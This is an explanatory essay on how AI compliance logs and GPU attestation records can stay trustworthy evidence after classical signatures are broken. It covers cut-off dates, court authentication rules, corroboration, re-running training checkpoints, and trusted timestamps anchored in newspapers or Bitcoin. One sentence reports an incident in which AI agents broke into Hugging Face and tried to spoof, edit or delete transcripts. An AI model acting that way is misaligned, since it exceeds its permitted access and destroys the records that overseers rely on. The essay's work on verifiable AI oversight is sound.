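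NIST, which sets the civilian standards, has proposed a slower schedule. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) would discourage the weakest classical signatures after 2030 and disallow all classical signatures after 2035. P-256 and P-384 are strong enough that only the 2035 limit would apply to them. The schedule was still a proposal when Regenscheid (2026) presented it for NIST in March.

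Officials base such dates partly on how long equipment takes to replace, so they are a poor guide to the break date. NIST's 2035 date is two years after the latest scenario for breaking a 256-bit curve in *Brace for impact*, while the executive order's 2031 date is within the range of scenarios.

### The weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

All of these estimates and deadlines were set with quantum computers in mind. In December 2026 it emerged that classical signatures might also be broken without a quantum computer.

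On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said jointly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told owners and suppliers of National Security Systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. NIST issued its own statement on 3 December, which gives no technical details, according to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026).

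Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's published results on lattice cryptography. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

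Nobody has officially said which algorithms are affected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to work it out from the NSA's technical guidance. In that guidance, the NSA tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and accepts P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as the minimum for root certificates that they cannot yet replace. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while P-384 and RSA may be adequate for now. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a threat without a quantum computer able to run it, and the agencies reported no advance in quantum computers.

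Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, infers less from the same list of algorithms. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so the agency would probably have named them again with or without a new attack. This strong objection leaves Valsorda's reading possible but unproven. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, likewise note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a broader warning from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his company had been briefed. Prince told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. He may know more than Valsorda or Hurst, or he may have kept the warning broad to avoid revealing the target.

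If Valsorda is right, the chips' P-384 signatures are not yet in danger, but an AI compliance log that an operator signs with a 256-bit scheme such as P-256 or Ed25519 may be. If Prince's warning is literally correct, both are in danger.

Breaking the signature scheme with ordinary computers would harm an archive in the same way as a quantum attack, but it could happen sooner because nobody would have to build a new kind of machine first. It would also be easier to hide and spread, because a mathematical method can be copied in a file and run on rented hardware, while a large quantum computer is a major engineering project with suppliers and staff.

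How soon classically signed records become unsafe depends on the cost of the attack. Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" might describe an attack that is barely practical and that only a few can afford. Most records would then be safe for a while, but someone trying to forge a maker's root key needs to succeed only once and can wait months for the result.

The announcement shows how uncertain the break date can be. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they cannot know whether somebody else found the same weaknesses earlier. The announcement does not show that the break date has passed, since a weakness may still be impractical to exploit. But a laboratory that wants to disown a true record can already cite an official statement that some cryptography now in use has a flaw.

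### Choosing a cut-off date

The regulator will accept forgeries made between the break and the cut-off if the cut-off is too late, and will reject good evidence if it is too early, including some that no operator could have saved. For example, a Hopper or Blackwell chip that can sign only with P-384 will keep doing so for as long as it runs, and the records it signs after the cut-off cannot have a seal from before it.

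The fictional laboratory's five years of attestation records, from 2025 to 2029, show how much is at stake.

| Cut-off date | Reason for choosing it | Records that could qualify if sealed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved their own systems | 437,280,000 (half) |
| 31 December 2031 | US agencies' deadline for post-quantum signatures | 876,480,000 (all) |
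| 31 December 2035 | NIST's proposed end for classical signatures | 876,480,000 (all) |

The last date is hard to defend because, under most of the scenarios above, it would let in several years of possible forgeries. The choice between the other two depends on the algorithm and on whether the signer can change it. An operator can usually move a compliance log to post-quantum signatures with a software update, so a mid-2027 cut-off for logs signed on 256-bit curves would cause little disruption and would allow for the possibility that Valsorda is right. Applying the same date to P-384 attestations would discard half the laboratory's archive because of a warning that may not apply to P-384. For those records, the end of 2031 is a reasonable provisional date if the regulator says from the start that it may move the date forward.

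Operators should plan for the cut-off to move earlier. For example, evidence might emerge in 2031 that P-384 was secretly broken two years before, and the regulator might move the cut-off back to 30 June 2029. If the laboratory had sealed its records every day since January 2025, it would lose the signature evidence for the last six months of 2029, or 88,320,000 records. If it had been waiting to seal everything in December 2031, just before the original deadline, it would lose the signature evidence for all 876,480,000 records.

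## Is an unprotected record worthless after the break?

Suppose nobody sealed a record before the cut-off date. It still has its classical signature, but by now somebody else could have made that signature. It is tempting to conclude that the record can no longer serve as evidence. The argument has two premises:

1. The signature was the only reason to believe the record.
2. Somebody could have forged the signature.

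If both are true, the record proves nothing. After the break the second premise is true, so the conclusion depends on the first.

Racioppi (2026) comes close to asserting the first premise in *Mandato*, a proposal for signed logs of what AI agents do. The proposal calls ordinary application logs "nearly worthless in a dispute" because they are unsigned, incomplete and easy to change. (Racioppi is building a product that would supply the signatures.) An archive with forgeable signatures is roughly equivalent to an unsigned one, so if Racioppi is right about unsigned logs, the laboratory's archive is nearly worthless too. But courts routinely accept unsigned computer records. In *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017) list emails, spreadsheets, texts and tweets among the evidence parties now commonly offer at trial, and people rarely sign text messages cryptographically.

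### How courts authenticate electronic records

In US federal courts, a party who offers a record must first authenticate it. Rule 901(a), in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, sets a low bar, requiring only enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what the party says it is. Several methods of authentication would suit the laboratory's archive.

| Rule | What the party can offer | How the laboratory might use it |
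|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(1) | Testimony from someone who knows what the item is | An engineer who ran the monitoring server testifies |
| 901(b)(4) | The item's contents, internal patterns and circumstances | The record fits the chip's other records from that week |
| 901(b)(9) | A description of a process or system, showing that it gives accurate results | An engineer explains how the chip measures its firmware |
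| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certification that such a system generated the record | The engineer signs a statement and need not appear |
| 902(14) | A written certification that data copied from a device match the original | A technician compares the hashes of the disk and the copy |

None of these routes requires a digital signature. Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* explains that Rule 902(13) combines the idea behind 901(b)(9) with the certifications companies already used for business records. The other side must receive notice and a fair chance to challenge the certification.

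Under Rule 902(14), matching hashes show only that the copy is faithful to the disk. If a forger altered the disk in 2036, a perfect copy will contain the forgery.

An authentic record can still be excluded under the rule against hearsay, which generally bars statements people made outside court when they are offered as proof of what they say. An archived guide for prosecutors, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Searching & Seizing Computers and Obtaining Electronic Evidence in Criminal Investigation Manual*, cites appeals court decisions from 2003, 2005 and 2007 holding that data generated by a machine alone are not hearsay, because no person stated anything. An attestation record should fall outside the rule for that reason, but a compliance log entry in which an employee wrote that a model passed its safety tests would not.

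The hearsay rules treat a log entry differently depending on who offers it as evidence. A regulator can use the laboratory's own statements against it. A laboratory that offers its log in its own defence will usually need the exception for routine business records. That exception requires that someone with knowledge supplied the information at or near the time of the event, as a regular practice. The regulator can defeat it by showing that the source of the information or the method of preparation was untrustworthy.

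The European Union's eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic signatures, also distinguishes admitting a record as evidence from believing it. A court may not refuse an electronic signature as evidence solely because it is electronic or because it falls short of the regulation's highest grade, called "qualified". A qualified signature needs a certified signing device and a certificate from an approved provider, and has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. The regulation also defines an electronic seal, which is an organisation's equivalent of a signature. This is different from the sealing described earlier. A court presumes that data under a qualified seal are intact and came from the stated source. It similarly presumes that the date on a qualified timestamp is accurate.

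A chip's attestation signature is unlikely to be qualified, since the chip's maker issues the certificates for its own purposes, so it would carry no presumption that the break could remove. An operator that puts a qualified seal on its compliance log does have that presumption to lose. The seal's validity depends on whether the certificate was valid, and whether the signer controlled the key, at the time of signing. A seal that the operator made in 2027 passes that test even if somebody breaks the algorithm in 2031, but the operator has to show that it made the seal in 2027. To address this problem, the regulation provides for qualified preservation services, which are meant to keep signatures trustworthy after the technology behind them ages.

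### Admissibility and weight

These rules mostly govern whether the court will consider a record at all (admissibility), not how far it then believes the record (weight).

US courts have refused to exclude computer records just because someone could have altered them, according to the Justice Department's manual. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), an appeals court called that possibility "plainly insufficient" to establish untrustworthiness. In *United States v. Glasser* (1985), another noted that if courts insisted on airtight security, they could admit almost no computer records. Without specific evidence of tampering, the possibility affects only how much weight the records are given. Those cases involved data that somebody with access to the computer could have edited, and a broken signature scheme puts signed records in the same position. The break alone should therefore not keep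 the laboratory's archive out of court.

A little probability shows how much weight the signature keeps. Finding a valid record that the chip was running approved firmware multiplies the odds that it really was by

(chance of finding such a record if it was) / (chance of finding one if it was not)

The top number is close to 1, because a monitored chip produces a record every hour. The bottom number, *q*, is the chance that, if the chip was not running approved firmware, somebody forged a record showing that it was. While signing keys are safe, *q* is tiny and the record is very strong evidence. After the break, *q* depends on who had a reason to forge the record and whether they could get the key. If recovering a key still costs a fortune and the laboratory has no known access to a suitable quantum computer, *q* might be 1 in 1,000, and the record multiplies the odds by about 1,000. If the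 laboratory is under investigation and owns such a computer, *q* might be one half, and the record only doubles the odds.

So even the signature keeps some value after the break date, but it loses most of that value in cases where a party capable of forging the record had a strong motive to do so.

### Who has to prove what?

US judges have been working on a similar problem with deepfakes. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c). Under the draft, a party who says that AI fabricated an item must first offer enough evidence to support that finding. If that party does so, the one offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic, which is a higher standard than the usual one.

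The draft's explanatory note says that a broad claim of fakery is not enough to start this process. It also discusses the "liar's dividend", the risk that juries stop trusting any evidence because they know fakes exist. Judges can already exclude such general arguments. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to allow a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

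This draft is not law. In May 2026 the Committee saw no present need for an amendment, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfake issues. It planned further discussion for the autumn. The draft is limited to generative AI, so it would not cover an ordinary program that signs a false record with a recovered key. It sets a higher standard because anyone can now make a deepfake cheaply. That reasoning would not fit signatures well while only a few governments can break them, but it would if somebody published a method that runs on rented computers.

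By analogy, though, a laboratory that wants to disown a true record would need specific evidence, such as signs of an intrusion into its storage, and not just the fact that quantum computers exist. Because the record came from its own archive, the laboratory would also have to explain how an enemy planted it there and why the backups match. Disowning a record is therefore probably harder in court than it would be if only the mathematics mattered.

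A Sydney court was much less forgiving in 2005, when it dismissed a speed-camera case and awarded the motorist costs. New South Wales' *Road Transport (Safety and Traffic Management) (Road Rules) Further Amendment Regulation 2004* had prescribed a code from the hash function MD5 as the security mark on speed-camera photographs used as evidence. Also in 2004, researchers at Shandong University showed how to make two files with the same MD5 hash. According to The Irish Times' *Australian case raises questions about digital speed cameras*, the motorist's lawyer argued that MD5 was discredited, and the roads authority told the court that it could not find an expert to vouch for the photographs.

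Nobody had to show that the photograph was false. An expert could have told the court that the research did not provide a way to alter an existing photograph while keeping its hash. The case is a limited precedent, because MD5 is a hash and not a signature scheme, and the authority called the result a one-off. But the authority had relied on one algorithm as proof and had nobody ready to support the photograph in any other way when a challenger attacked that algorithm.

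New South Wales later changed who had to bring evidence in camera cases, for a different reason. In a 2006 speech recorded in the NSW Legislative Council Hansard (*Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Evidence) Bill*), the roads minister complained about a Supreme Court ruling that even slight or unconvincing evidence could displace the camera evidence. Some courts had then accepted a driver's bare denial. Under the bill, a driver who disputed the camera had to call an expert and establish a reasonable possibility that it had not worked properly.

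A legislature could allocate the burden for AI records in the same way. It could reasonably require an operator that relies on its own unsealed records after the cut-off date to corroborate them, since the operator had the chance to seal them. When a regulator uses an operator's records against it, the operator should have to give a specific reason to doubt them.

### What can support a record without its signature?

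The best support for an unprotected record is a copy that somebody else received before the break. If an outside auditor received the 2027 archive in January 2028, and nobody could forge P-384 signatures at that time, then the signatures in the auditor's copy are genuine. Comparing the current archive with the auditor's copy takes little work, because hashes remain secure after the break and one hash can cover a whole year's records. A forger would have to replace the auditor's copy, along with any backups and delivery records, or persuade the auditor to lie.

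The laboratory's own dated backups are weaker. If they are on disks that the laboratory controls, the forger can rewrite them and change their dates. Tapes in an outside company's vault are better, because the forger would also have to get at the tapes and falsify the company's log of when it collected them.

Several backups on one network may count as only one source. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) cites the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where investigators documented attempts by agents to spoof, edit or delete transcripts. A backup that the same agents or employees could reach would have been little help. Brömme also notes that even a tamper-evident log still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

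Purchase and electricity records are useful against a different kind of forgery. In the earlier example, a rival recovers the maker's root key and invents 5,000 chips to suggest that the laboratory ran an undeclared cluster. At 700 watts each, the rated maximum for an H100 server module, those chips would draw 3.5 megawatts, or about 30,700 megawatt-hours a year at full power, before cooling. The rival would need to falsify the electricity company's meter readings, the maker's production and sales records, and the delivery paperwork, which all belong to companies with little reason to help.

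Such records can show whether a cluster existed, but they provide very little evidence about the firmware on one chip during one hour. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) think it would probably be difficult even to classify what chips are doing from their power consumption if a well-resourced government is trying to hide it.

They are more optimistic about interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can test many kinds of claim. Somebody had to prepare the unapproved firmware, schedule the work and switch off monitoring. Those steps probably left messages, work orders and restart logs in other systems. A forger would have to find and change all of them, and also rely on several people to keep quiet.

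### Re-running part of a training run

A compliance log can contain something that an investigator can test by computation. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers usually save them at intervals as checkpoints. Suppose the laboratory's log holds the hash of each checkpoint, and the laboratory also kept the checkpoints, the training data and the code. The investigator could then:

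1. Choose a stretch of the run between two checkpoints.
2. Check that the saved weights at the start match the logged hash.
3. Load those weights and repeat the training with the logged data and code.
4. Hash the resulting weights and compare the result with the next hash in the log.

A forger cannot write down an arbitrary hash and later find weights to fit it. To pass the check everywhere, the forger would have to do a real training run that produces each checkpoint from the one before, and supply matching data and code. If the final model was public in 2027, the false run would also have to end with exactly those weights, which would be much harder.

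The investigator can repeat a random sample of the stretches. If a fraction *f* of them is false and the investigator tests *n*, the chance of missing every false one is about

(1 − *f*)^*n*

If 10% of the stretches in a run's record are false, testing 29 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run with 1,000 equal stretches, that takes 2.9% of the original computing. But if the forger changed only one stretch, the same sample has a 2.9% chance of including it.

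An exact match also depends on how the original training was run. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and chips working in parallel don't always add in the same order. A difference of one bit changes the whole hash, so the laboratory would have to fix the order of operations in 2027 and still have compatible chips and software in 2036. Otherwise the investigator must compare the weights themselves and allow for small differences, which makes forgery somewhat easier. Storage is also an obstacle, because 1,000 checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each take up 2,000 terabytes, and resuming training requires additional data.

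Scher and Thiergart discuss partial re-running as a way to check what a data centre declares. They say it would need a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the code, data or weights, which they call a tall order. A domestic regulator with legal powers to inspect the laboratory might find it easier.

If re-running a logged computation produces a perfect match, that is good evidence that the computation is possible as described, but it does not establish the date. A forger in 2036 could carry out a harmless training run and log it as having happened in 2027, probably at much lower cost than in 2027. Placing the computation in the past requires a dated copy of the log or other outside evidence. A match also does not show that the log includes every run the laboratory carried out.

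### Where corroboration runs out

Defenders of the original claim can reasonably reply that few people will corroborate routine records, even if doing so may be possible in principle. The laboratory's archive holds 876,480,000 attestation records. If an investigator spent one minute on each, the job would take about 7,300 working years of 2,000 hours. Re-running training doesn't help with these records, because a chip's firmware record contains no weight hashes.

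A bulk copy avoids the cost of checking records one at a time, but it only helps if someone made it before the break and kept it outside the laboratory. Auditors often take samples, which will probably miss the hour that later matters. If an auditor chose 10,000 records at random from the whole archive, the chance of including the one from 14:00 on 12 May would be about 1 in 88,000.

The bigger weakness is that the sources are not independent. The laboratory controls the archive, most of the backups, the restart logs and the employees who can explain them. If the laboratory is the suspect, these sources may all be false together, so ten of them might be little better than one. Outside records such as electricity bills are harder to falsify, but they rarely help answer a question about a particular chip.

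The first premise is therefore false as a general rule, but it can be nearly true of a particular record. A routine record that only the suspect kept, and that left no trace elsewhere, depended almost entirely on its signature.

### Deciding the case of 12 May 2027

In the earlier example, the regulator in 2036 wants to know whether the chip was running approved firmware at 14:00 on 12 May 2027. The laboratory produces an unsealed record indicating that it was. The regulator has adopted 31 December 2031 as the cut-off date for P-384 signatures.

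In the first version, the record exists only in the laboratory's archive. A US court would probably admit it if an engineer certified that the monitoring system worked properly. The regulator should still give it little weight, because the laboratory benefits from the record, controlled the challenge list, the filing dates and the storage, and could have had the signature forged at any time since the break. The regulator should find that the laboratory has not shown what the chip was running. If the rules require the laboratory to prove compliance, it has failed to do so for that hour. If the regulator has to prove a violation, it needs other evidence, because the weak record does not prove one.

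In the second version, an auditor received the full 2027 archive on 20 January 2028 and has kept it on its own storage. The auditor's copy contains the same record with the same hash, and the auditor's email and billing systems confirm the delivery. A forger would have needed to recover a P-384 signing key by January 2028, almost four years before the cut-off, or to corrupt the auditor. The regulator can therefore accept that the chip signed the record.

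The laboratory could still have cheated in 2027 without forging a signature, by restoring the approved firmware at 15:00, having the chip produce an extra record and filing it under 14:00. The break makes no difference to this possibility. But the auditor's copy also includes the chip's restart log, which shows no restart on 12 May, and changing the firmware would normally have required one. Unless there is some sign that the laboratory falsified that log before the auditor received it, the regulator should find that the chip was running the approved firmware.

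## How does a trusted timestamp protect an old signature?

In the second version of the 12 May case, the auditor's copy settled the matter because it showed that the chip's signature already existed in January 2028, when nobody could have forged it. A trusted timestamp gives the same kind of proof without anyone copying an archive. The laboratory sends a hash to an outside organisation, the timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs the result and sends it back.

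### How an authority issues a token

The usual protocol is RFC 3161, an internet standard that Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. For the record of 12 May 2027, the exchange would go like this:

1. The laboratory puts the record, its signature and the certificate chain into one file and hashes it. It sends the authority the hash, the name of the hash function and, preferably, a fresh random number.
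2. The authority checks that the hash has the right length for that function. It does not examine the hash any further, and it never sees the record.
3. The authority writes a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number it has not used before and the laboratory's random number.
4. It signs the token with a key that it uses only for timestamps, and returns it.
5. The laboratory checks the signature, the hash and the random number, makes sure that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate, and files the token with the record.

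An appendix to the standard describes a shorter method for signed files, in which the client hashes only the signature. For an archive that has to outlast ECDSA, this leaves a gap. Anyone who has the old record can work out the point *R* = *k*·*G* behind its signature (*r*, *s*). A forger can then write a new record with hash *h*′ and compute

*Q*′ = (*s*·*R* − *h*′·*G*) / *r*

The old signature passes the check on the new record with *Q*′ as the public key. A forger who has recovered the chip maker's root key can issue a certificate that assigns *Q*′ to a chip. The false record would then have a genuine timestamp from 2027, because the authority stamped that signature then. Hashing the record and certificates along with the signature prevents this.

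### The argument from prior existence

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, explained why a timestamp can preserve a signature after its scheme fails. If *p* is the time on the token and *q* is now the break date, their argument has three premises:

1. The signature existed at time *p*.
2. Nobody except the key holder could have made it before *q*.
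3. *p* is earlier than *q*.

The key holder must therefore have made the signature, because it existed before forgery became possible at *q*.

The token is the evidence for premise 1. That premise would be false if the authority gave the wrong time, if somebody forged the token, or if somebody found a second file with the same hash. SHA-384 makes finding such a file infeasible, but the other two are real dangers.

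Premise 2 can fail without any advance in mathematics. Suppose an intruder copies the signing key from the laboratory's log server in 2026, signs a false entry in 2027 and has an honest authority timestamp it. The token is correct and *p* is years before *q*, but the key holder did not sign the entry. A key held in a chip is harder to steal, but faulty software can expose it. If the chip signs two different records with the same random number *k*, anyone who has both signed records can use a laptop to solve the two signing equations for *k* and the private key *d*.

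A timestamp helps once somebody notices the theft, because it supplies the trustworthy date that revocation lacks. Adams and colleagues tell the checker to confirm that the time on the token is within the certificate's validity period and before any revocation. If the laboratory revoked its log key on 1 June 2027, an entry with a token from 12 May would pass and one with a token from 2 June would fail. But as Maniatis and colleagues note, a thief who uses the key before the owner reports it stolen leaves signatures that look just like the owner's. The RFC lets a checker's policy give signers a set time to report a theft, and a cautious checker would treat a signature as provisional until that time is up.

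The revocation lists need protection too. They are usually signed with RSA or ECDSA, so in 2036 a laboratory wanting to disown a record could forge a list that records its key as stolen in April 2027. In *A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems*, Dilly and Martina propose checking each signature when the archive receives it, then sealing the result together with the document's hash, the signature, the certificates and the revocation information. They warn that the seal preserves whatever the checker saw at the time, even if the signature was already a forgery.

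Premise 3 depends on the break date, which is unknown, so in practice *p* has to fall before the regulator's cut-off date. The regulator may move that date earlier, so an operator should timestamp early.

Early stamping also limits what the key holder can do. We can infer from the argument who signed the record and that they signed it no later than *p*, but not exactly when. A laboratory that stamps its log once a year can therefore rewrite any entry from the past year and sign it again with its own key. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, recommended routinely stamping business documents when they are created, because a company rarely knows then which ones will later incriminate it, and by the time it finds out, it is too late to change them. This works less well against a laboratory that plans its misconduct, since it knows in advance which hour's activity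 it will want to hide.

### Dating a record from both sides

A timestamp gives the latest possible date for a record, and the random challenge gives the earliest. Bayer and colleagues combine the two into a general method. Including something that nobody could have predicted shows that a document is recent, and using the document to cause something that other people can observe shows that it is old.

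Suppose the regulator's server sent the chip a challenge at 13:59 on 12 May 2027, and the authority's token for the answer is dated 14:02. The chip must have made the record in those three minutes. The timestamp stops the laboratory from making an extra record after 15:00 and filing it under 14:00.

The challenge prevents the opposite fraud, in which the laboratory passes off an old record as new. If the laboratory chose its own challenges, it could have the chip make the record at 11:00, load the unapproved firmware at noon, and send the record for stamping at 14:02. The record would then have a correct timestamp despite being three hours old.

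A regulator might not want to send 480,000 challenges a day. The laboratory's server could instead create each 32-byte challenge by hashing the chip's serial number together with an unpredictable public value, such as the hash of the newest Bitcoin block. Anyone could repeat the calculation later. The lower bound would be the time that block appeared.

A forger in 2036 can look up the public values from 2027, so only the timestamp can rule out a forgery made after the signature scheme was broken.

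### A forger can backdate the token too

Timestamp authorities have generally signed their tokens with RSA or ECDSA. Once these algorithms are broken, a forger can recover an authority's signing key from its certificate and sign a token dated 14:02 on 12 May 2027 for a record they have just invented. The token will pass every check in the RFC. The forger now needs two keys instead of one, but recovering the second takes little extra work for someone who can recover the first.

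The authority's key is also a more valuable target than a chip's key, because a forger who has it can backdate documents for all the authority's clients. According to DigiCert's *RFC3161 compliant Time Stamp Authority (TSA) server*, an industry rule requires authorities to renew their timestamping certificates at least every 15 months. If each renewal brings a new key, an authority would use at least four keys between 2025 and 2029, but a forger would need only the one in use on the chosen date.

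Adams and colleagues concluded that if a thief gets an authority's key, nobody can trust any token signed with it. They suggested two ways to limit the damage. A client can get tokens from two authorities, which works well against a thief but poorly against a quantum computer if both authorities use classical signatures. Or the authority can keep a list of every token it issues, so that a forged token can be detected because it isn't on the list. The list would still work after the break if the authority is still operating in 2036 and has kept the list where a forger could not add to it.

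The chip's signature scheme therefore has to stay secure only until the authority stamps the record, but the authority's scheme has to stay secure until somebody checks the token or the archive gets a fresh timestamp.

A classical token can still protect a record if it uses a stronger signature scheme than the record does. If Valsorda is right that the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 affect 256-bit curves but not RSA, an RSA token would protect a compliance log signed with Ed25519 for as long as RSA remains secure.

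### Who offers post-quantum tokens in late 2026?

A timestamp authority can switch its signature scheme to ML-DSA without changing the protocol. RFC 3161 tokens use CMS, a general format for signed messages, and *Use of the ML-DSA Signature Algorithm in the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)* (Salter, Raine and Van Geest, 2025) specifies how to use ML-DSA in that format.

Timestamp services are further behind in adopting post-quantum signatures. Dilly and Martina found no post-quantum service that suited their experiment, so they issued tokens on their own computer. Mobile-ID's *Trusted PQC TSA & Long-Term Evidence* (2026) describes a post-quantum timestamp authority, but lists it as a controlled pilot. Sigstore (2025), a project that provides free signing services for software, plans to use post-quantum signatures in its timestamp authority once reliable libraries exist in the Go programming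 language. DigiCert replaced three of its timestamping certificates in September 2026, but does not list a post-quantum option alongside its public server's address.

Software for running an authority is easier to find. Entrust's *Timestamping Authority integration report* lists RSA, ECDSA and all three strengths of ML-DSA as schemes that the company's product can use. A laboratory could install this software today, but it would then control both the clock and the key, so a regulator should not count the results as outside timestamps. An auditor or a government agency could run the same software for the laboratory, which is probably the quickest way to get independent post-quantum tokens.

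Cost does not explain the delay. On an ordinary laptop-class processor, Dilly and Martina measured these typical times and file sizes:

| Signature on the token | Median time to issue | Size of the resulting evidence file |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, 4,096 bits | 29 milliseconds | 10 KiB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 milliseconds | 30 KiB |
| SLH-DSA, faster of two versions tested | 147 milliseconds | 94 KiB |

ML-DSA was faster than RSA. SLH-DSA is slower and bulkier, but its security does not depend on lattices, so Dilly and Martina suggest that high-stakes archives could get one token of each kind for the same hash. A more likely reason for the delay is that the industry has dealt with encryption first. Ivezic (2026) reports in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* that the research organisation MITRE found post-quantum key exchange already shipping in products while signatures lagged.

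### What if the authority lies?

A post-quantum token stops outsiders from forging the date, but the authority that issues the token still can. In 2036 a corrupt authority could set its clock back nine years and sign a valid ML-DSA token for a record that the laboratory had just invented, and nothing in the RFC exchange would reveal the false date.

Haber and Stornetta raised this problem in 1991 and solved it by linking each timestamp to the ones before it. When the authority receives request number *n*, it issues a signed certificate

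*C*ₙ = (*n*, *t*ₙ, *id*ₙ, *y*ₙ, *L*ₙ)

where *t*ₙ is the time, *id*ₙ identifies the client, *y*ₙ is the hash to be stamped, and *L*ₙ is the link. The link contains the time, client and hash from request *n* − 1, along with a hash of the previous link. The authority also tells each client who made the next request.

Suppose the authority later wants to insert a new hash between requests 500 and 501. Another client already holds the certificate for request 501, and its link contains the hash from request 500. The authority cannot add the new hash to that link without finding a collision. A suspicious checker can compare certificates with client 501, then with client 502, and as far along the chain as they like.

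Haber and Stornetta remark that the scheme does not depend on signatures to establish when a document was stamped. Signatures do stop outsiders from issuing certificates in the authority's name, and that protection ends when the signature algorithm is broken. But a forger still has to make the false certificate agree with the certificates that other clients have kept.

The remaining attack is to invent a false chain, with false clients, long enough that the checker gives up before reaching a real one. Clients also lose their certificates or go out of business, so by 2036 a checker might have no client left to contact. The solution is to tie the chain to something everyone can see.

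### Publishing a hash in a newspaper

Bayer and colleagues proposed combining all the hashes from a given period into one and printing it in a newspaper. To combine four hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the authority computes

*root* = *H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*))

where *H* is the hash function. The client who submitted *a* keeps *b* and *H*(*c*, *d*), and can use them to recompute the root at any time. The number of hashes that each client has to keep grows slowly. With a million submissions it is 20.

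Once the newspaper is published, backdating a record means changing the copies in libraries, many of them on microfilm, and a quantum computer doesn't help with that. Anyone checking the record can do so without the timestamping authority's signature or certificate, even if the authority no longer exists.

A message in May (1994), a mailing-list post, reported that the research company Bellcore had been putting this idea into practice for more than two years by printing its roots in the Sunday *New York Times* every week. Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof* describes a commercial version of the service, whose seals link to values printed in the same newspaper.

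*MoPS* (Weinert, Demirel and colleagues, 2017) compares what a checker has to trust in each case. A signed token requires an honest authority, a secure signature scheme, a secure hash and a system of certificates. A published hash requires a secure hash, a publication that nobody can alter, and a way to confirm when it appeared. The last requirement can be hard to meet because, as Maniatis and colleagues point out, a checker decades later has to find the authentic printed value, and a dishonest authority could supply a false one. A regulator could avoid this problem by cutting out the notice each week and keeping it.

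A weekly notice dates a record imprecisely. Maniatis and colleagues describe services that link timestamps every second but publish only once a week, so a dishonest authority could misdate a document within that week. The chip's record from Wednesday 12 May 2027 would fall between the notices of Sunday 9 May and Sunday 16 May, and these could not show what the chip was running at 14:00 rather than 15:00. But a four-day delay hardly matters for establishing whether the signature existed before a break that came years later.

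### Anchoring a hash in a blockchain

Bitcoin can serve the same purpose as the newspaper, but more quickly. Thousands of computers keep copies of its public ledger, which gains a new block about every ten minutes. Each block contains the hash of the previous block. A timestamping service combines its clients' hashes into a root and puts the root in a Bitcoin transaction. The checker follows the hashes from the record to the root and then to the block. Brömme defines the time of such an anchor as when the ledger verifiably includes it, which may be later than the event in the record. Bitcoin's block times can also be off by an hour or two, because the rules give the computers that make blocks some freedom in setting them.

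Bitcoin transactions are signed on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so a forger with a quantum computer could steal coins. The old anchors would still hold, because the checker only needs to confirm that the root was in a block by a certain date, not who signed the transaction containing it. Hashes fix that block's position in the chain. TimeBinder's *Can Quantum Computers Break a Bitcoin Timestamp?* (2026) makes the same distinction between signatures and SHA-256. TimeBinder has a commercial interest because it sells timestamps, but the mathematics supports this distinction.

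To add a false root to a block from May 2027, a forger in May 2036 would have to rebuild that block and roughly 473,000 later ones. Each block takes many guesses to make because its hash must fall below a very low threshold. If the honest network kept a constant speed, a forger with twice its computing power would need nine years to catch up, and one with ten times its power would need a year. Grover's algorithm would not help the forger much. When the network makes 10^21 guesses a second, one block takes about 6 × 10^23 guesses, which Grover's algorithm cuts to nearly 800 billion sequential steps. Even at a thousand steps a second, one block would take more than 20 years.

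The indirect effects are harder to predict. If thieves emptied old accounts, the price might collapse, and many of the companies that make blocks might switch off their machines. Rewriting recent blocks would then become much cheaper. Rewriting blocks from 2027 would still require repeating years of computation, but the network might no longer exist to keep the true copy. A regulator can guard against losing it by saving the block headers, the short summaries that contain the chain of hashes. At 80 bytes each, the headers take up about 4 megabytes a year.

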